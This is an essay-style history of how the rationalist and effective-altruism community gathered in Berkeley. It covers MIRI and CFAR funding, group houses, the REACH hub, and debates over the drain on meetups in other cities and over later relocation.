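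With one exception, the reviewers found the work difficult but unimpressive. The advisers compared all of it with what a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. They agreed that it was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, in which large networks learn from data, led to transformative AI within twenty years. That judgment has held up, since today's most capable systems all use deep learning.

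MIRI had predicted that reviewers with so little time would be unimpressed whether or not the research was good. If so, their low opinion is weak evidence about its quality. Open Philanthropy accepted that its own judgment might be wrong. It had "strong reservations" about the research, but it credited MIRI with working on the problem for years when few others did, describing it in detail as early as 2001, and helping to start CFAR and SPARC. It therefore gave $500,000 for one year instead of the $1.5 million a year for two years it had considered.

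MIRI (2016) called this its largest grant to date. With the grant, $300,000 from the donor Blake Borgeson, and continued support from others, it expected to double its research team again. MIRI would have survived without the grant, since it had more than its annual budget of about $2 million in reserve and expected at least $1.6 million from other donors.

Those other donors had kept the institute going for a decade. Peter Thiel matched $100,000 of donations in the winter of 2005 to 2006, and according to Timelines he remained an important donor until 2015. In the winter of 2010 to 2011, Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, and Edwin Evans offered to match $125,000. The institute thus established its place in the community with money from technology investors and individual supporters, before Open Philanthropy existed.

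The grants came too late to have started the Berkeley cluster. Sloan's meetups were already crowded more than five years before the first grant, and CFAR opened four years before it. GiveWell also moved too late, and it moved to San Francisco. The grants cannot have brought many people to the area directly, either. Even the larger sum that Open Philanthropy declined to give MIRI would have added only four to six full-time researchers, and CFAR planned to hire a few assistants and operations staff.

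The grants could still have enlarged the community by keeping the workshops going and by showing that a large funder took its concerns seriously. Much of that effect must have come after the period described here. In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted MIRI a further $3,750,000 over three years (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support (2017)*), two and a half times as much per year as in 2016.

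### A house on Ward Street

In July 2017 the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, whose blog Slate Star Codex had many rationalist readers, told them that a three-bedroom house was available on Ward Street in Berkeley for $4,100 a month. In the notice, which LessWrong reproduces, he wrote that the street was "quickly becoming the center of the rationalist scene in Berkeley" and that the people there wanted as many others as possible to live near them. Alexander was about to move to California and would stay on the street at first. Two weeks later the researcher Katja Grace published a post called "Be my neighbor".

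Alexander and Grace wanted neighbours, not recruits for an employer, and each new household made the street more attractive to the next. By then there were enough group houses to hold a competition, the Rationalist House Games, whose website dates from that May. The houses also made the area affordable. One commenter on mingyuan's essay had lived in north Oakland since about 2014, mostly in group houses or with a partner, and had paid more than $1,000 a month in rent in only one of those years.

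Much of the social life took place inside these houses. *Reflections on Berkeley REACH* (2018), by a resident writing as stardust, says that people there invited those they already knew and trusted. This gave someone with friends in Berkeley a strong reason to live there rather than in Mountain View, but offered much less to someone who knew nobody.

Friendship explains why people wanted to live on the same street better than the offices do, and it fits Sloan's wish for closer friends. It cannot explain the first arrivals, because someone had to be there before friends could follow.

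The pandemic of 2020 partly tested whether work kept people in Berkeley, because jobs went online and people no longer needed to live near an office. Most of the rationalist houses that mingyuan knew moved or broke up. Those who stayed mainly did so because their friends were there or because they hoped the others would come back. But the pandemic also kept friends apart, so the departures do not show that work had been keeping people in Berkeley.

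When mingyuan asked where the community might go instead, one commenter thought the first step would be to consult MIRI, CFAR and the other organisations. The commenter found the idea really interesting but was probably "too tied to my group house" to take part.

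## Whether gathering in Berkeley did good

The commenter was Scott Alexander, who had moved to California three years earlier. He called the Bay Area "a terrible place to live in many ways" but argued for staying because it was good for recruiting. He thought MIRI could more easily persuade a top programmer to move there than to Phoenix or Blackpool, even if it had to pay enough to cover Bay Area house prices. He also argued that occasional LessWrong readers who hadn't yet joined the community were more likely to live there than anywhere else the community might move.

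Members were publicly arguing about the move to Berkeley by 2017. They disagreed about how much a typical newcomer benefited, whether other cities lost more than Berkeley gained, and whether people who might have written on LessWrong were instead just talking in one another's homes.

### What a newcomer gained

Alexander expected a great deal from his move to the Bay Area. In *To The Great City!*, Alexander (2017) compared it to Athens in 400 BC and Florence in 1400. When he left the Bay Area in 2013 to train as a psychiatrist in Michigan, he wrote himself a letter to open if he ever wanted to stay in Michigan. He never had to open it. He told readers that he hated San Francisco and mostly liked the people. One reader asked where these people were, because he or she had lived in the area for a couple of years without making a local friend. Another said Alexander wouldn't have that problem,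 since everyone would want to spend time with him.

In February 2018, after interviewing people from eight meetup groups, mingyuan made the case for ordinary members moving to a major hub. *What Do We Mean By Meetups* called this "one of the best things a person can do" to reduce existential risk. (The post originally said "the Bay" instead of "a major hub".) mingyuan argued that people who moved could work for the community's organisations and would have hundreds of like-minded people around them, some of whom might join them in starting new projects.

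CFAR published figures that seem to support her. CFAR (2017) surveyed all its former participants in May 2016, and again in June 2017, to find out whose "expected impact" on the world had increased because of CFAR. Staff read the answers and counted a person if they judged that the person was doing high-impact work or taking concrete steps towards it, that this was much better than what the person had been doing before, and that CFAR had played a significant part in the change. Giving $5,000 to effective charities could be enough, if the person would not have given it without CFAR.

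Staff counted 159 of the 894 former participants. Of those 159, 29% said they had moved to the Bay Area because of CFAR, compared with 7% of the others. CFAR warned that this did not show moving had increased anyone's impact, since people especially excited about rationality and effective altruism might be more likely both to move and to do important work. A job in AI safety could also explain both the move and the work, and 15 of the 159 had worked or collaborated with MIRI.

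Another problem, which CFAR did not mention, is that both measures count only people whom CFAR influenced. Suppose 200 people take a course that changes nothing for half of them. Of the other 100, 30 move because of the course and 50 do more good because of it. If moving makes no difference to how much good they do, 15 of those 50 will be movers, or 30%. The remaining 150 people will also include 15 movers, or 10%. That gap is nearly as large as the one CFAR found, even though moving had no effect in this example.

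About half of the former participants did not answer the survey, and many who did gave few details. A fairer test might have compared foreigners who won a US work visa by lottery with those who lost, since the two groups would have been alike on average, but CFAR probably had too few of them.

The strongest attack on the migration came in November 2017, in *The Craft & The Community* by the pseudonymous bendini (2017). bendini imagined a software engineer who leaves a low-stress job in Ohio for a room in Berkeley and a job at Facebook's headquarters in Menlo Park. He spends 50 hours a week in the office and 15 in traffic, which leaves him 18 waking hours after chores, meals and work email. He stops writing the blog that had brought him to the community's attention. The engineer is fictional, bendini was judging Berkeley from a distance, and a job in San Francisco would have meant a manageable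 train ride. But high rents do make it hard to give up a well-paid job for the kind of project that mingyuan hoped newcomers would start.

Loneliness is better documented. It was the theme of the Bay Area's secular winter solstice celebration in 2014 and 2015. In a summary quoted on LessWrong, community organiser Raymond Arnold said that people kept arriving on "a dream and a promise of community" and found that everyone was trying to see the same tiny number of well-connected people.

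In the comments on Alexander's post, Arnold wrote that things had since improved, and he did not blame the well-connected people. He thought a person can keep only four to seven close friends and know another 12 to 30 people reasonably well. If 400 people all hope to befriend the same 20, those 20 can form at most 140 close friendships, and most of those are already with old friends. Newcomers could befriend one another instead, but they needed somewhere to meet. Lucas Sloan had found in 2011 that a crowded monthly meetup was a poor place to make close friends.

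In 2017 Arnold ran the Hufflepuff Unconference, named after the Harry Potter school house that values loyalty and hard work. Stardust, the Berkeley resident who later described the city's private social life, volunteered there for a new welcoming committee and became the person newcomers wrote to. Stardust could only tell them that most of the interesting conversations happened at private events, and offer to meet them first in order to vouch for them. They rarely accepted, and stardust generally never heard from them again. Several planned series of events failed, partly because there was no convenient place to hold them.

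In March 2018 stardust rented the lower floor of a group house for $4,500 a month. It had once been a café that hosted rationalist meetups, and before that the office of MIRI and CFAR. Stardust named it REACH, the Rationality and Effective Altruism Community Hub, and personally paid for the first two months. The Centre for Effective Altruism refused to give it a grant because the project had no track record and no clear measure of success. Supporters then took just over two weeks to pledge $2,500 a month.

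During one week in April stardust counted 50 guests, perhaps counting some more than once, and by May visitors filled the two guest rooms at least three-quarters of the time. Stardust reported many friendly conversations that would not otherwise have happened. People wanted a public place to meet, but nobody measured whether having one made them less lonely. In June the landlady raised the rent to $6,000.

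### What other cities lost

Sarah Constantin, who lived on a Berkeley street with her friends as neighbours, started the sharpest exchange in August 2017 with *The Craft is Not The Community* (Constantin, 2017). She wrote approvingly that the community's core value in practice was "unconditional tolerance of weirdos". Members were building a haven for people who did not fit in elsewhere, with shared houses, plans for a school and the beginnings of mutual aid. But she thought they were bad at projects aimed at the outside world, and should do those with outsiders and by outsiders' rules.

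The New York blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought that what Constantin described was a disaster. "The rationalists took on Berkeley, and Berkeley won," he wrote in *What Is Rationalist Berkley's Community Culture* (2017). In his view, many of the best people had ruined their local groups by leaving them for a culture devoted to living pleasantly instead of saving the world. He admitted that people who lived in Berkeley could better judge whether Constantin was right. Arnold, who was then driving across the country to live there, had a different impression. Whenever he visited, he felt a "palpable buzz", a shared assumption that of course one might try to save the world.

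In a comment that bendini quotes, Mowshowitz accused the Bay Area community of "a systematic recruitment war". He had watched his best friends leave one by one, and each departure gave his other friends another reason to go. He had been under pressure to move too, and it had made his life substantially worse. Someone replied that they no longer had the will to keep their local group going because any capable newcomer would leave too.

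bendini argued that all this coming and going also harmed Berkeley, because people keep promises partly to protect their reputation with those they will meet again. Suppose breaking a promise saves someone $1,000, and the goodwill they lose is worth $100 a month. Breaking it then pays for anyone who expects to be gone within ten months. As an example, bendini cited Arnold's notes from the Unconference, which describe residents who simply left their group houses, even with a signed lease, while those who stayed felt it was their job to find a replacement.

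In a May 2018 reply to Mowshowitz, Evan Gaensbauer wrote that Melbourne's core members left because they wanted to work on existential risk. That does not sound much like a recruitment war, though their reason for leaving did not console the people they left behind.

Chicago lost people in much the same way. mingyuan joined a small group there in March 2015, and three months later the other four members all moved to the Bay Area to work for effective altruist organisations. She thought they were almost certainly right to go, because Chicago offered them no community and no way to do such work. But she also thought that when the most committed people leave a city where little is happening, even less happens there, which drives more people away. She thought Seattle had kept a large group because many members did not want to leave their jobs at companies such as Amazon and Microsoft.

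Groups also struggled for reasons unrelated to Berkeley. In Chicago, the universities were so far apart that any meeting place was inconvenient for somebody. According to *Meetups*, bendini later stopped organising meetups too, because they "were providing so little value". Most people who came seemed content with an undemanding social group.

Nobody has added up the gains and losses. The move probably did more good than harm when a job was waiting, as it was for the four from Chicago, because they could not have done the same work at home. The balance looks worse for people who left a thriving group in New York or Melbourne with only a hope of finding friends or something useful to do.

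### What went unwritten

A member quoted on LessWrong had felt for some time that in-person discussions, for example at CFAR workshops, had "far outstripped" what people put in blog posts. If so, readers in other cities were missing the best of the conversation. *On the importance of Less Wrong, or another single conversational locus*, from late 2016, complains instead that writers no longer had one place where they could count on readers to respond, and to object if someone later ignored their evidence.

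The migration to Berkeley does not explain this scattering well. Alexander's blog, Slate Star Codex, had drawn many of the community's readers away from LessWrong, and he wrote it from Michigan for four years. Conversations that people never wrote down are harder to assess.

In September 2017, five weeks after Constantin complained about outward-facing projects, the programmer Oliver Habryka and his colleagues in Berkeley set out their plan for LessWrong 2.0, a rebuilt site that would give writers a shared forum again. At least 100 people came to the launch party at REACH the following April. Habryka had moved to the Bay Area because MIRI and CFAR were there, and he later said he would probably never have started the site if he had not known one of his colleagues socially. The site is the best example of living close together producing something useful to people elsewhere, and the only such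 story that mingyuan felt confident telling.

### Staying or leaving

80,000 Hours had already returned to Britain when the pandemic emptied many of Berkeley's group houses in 2020. MIRI was thinking of leaving too, mainly for rural New Hampshire or the Toronto area. mingyuan, who by then worked for MIRI, summed up six weeks of debate in *Location Discussion Takeaways* (2020). She disliked the Bay Area and would have preferred Oxford, but she advised everyone to stay. She and her housemates went through all the rationalists they knew and could think of only five who might follow MIRI to New Hampshire.

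She also raised her estimate of the community's pre-pandemic size to at least 400 people. She had counted about 38 group houses in Berkeley and San Francisco, and assumed that each held five people and that half the community lived in such houses. She conceded to Mowshowitz that groups in other cities might have been stronger without the "Berkeley brain drain", as she called it.

In May 2021, MIRI's staff opened another public discussion about moving, but MIRI was still in Berkeley a year later. About 125 people came to a Berkeley meetup in August 2021, according to *Open Thread 187* on Alexander's new blog. Similar events had drawn about 150 before the pandemic.

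One of mingyuan's arguments against a rural site was that people would be afraid to leave a place where MIRI was all they had, whereas in the Bay Area they could change jobs and keep their friends. That freedom bears on the charge, which reporters raised again in 2025, that the community was as close-knit as a cult. By then police suspected the Zizians, a splinter group that had turned against the Berkeley organisations, of involvement in four murders. The religion scholar Greg Epstein told The New York Times that it would not take much more for the wider community to count as a cult. Anna Salamon compared the Zizians' beliefs, not the wider community's, to those of a doomsday cult. The charge has some basis for the years up to 2016, because a few small organisations gave some members their work, friends and sense of purpose, and Mowshowitz felt pressure to join them. But many newcomers complained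 that nobody took them in, and members published harsh criticism of the community on its own forum.

By 2025 much of Berkeley's appeal lay in Lighthaven, a conference venue that rationalists run. In *Do you love Berkeley, or do you just love Lighthaven conferences?*, an organiser from Boston agreed that more rationalists lived in Berkeley than anywhere else, but warned visitors considering a move that many of the friends they made at a conference would fly home afterwards. The organiser advised them to ask where those people lived. Someone who had moved from New York to Berkeley replied that it had been "an incredibly good decision for my social life", but had heard that some people who arrived without a professional connection took years to find good company.
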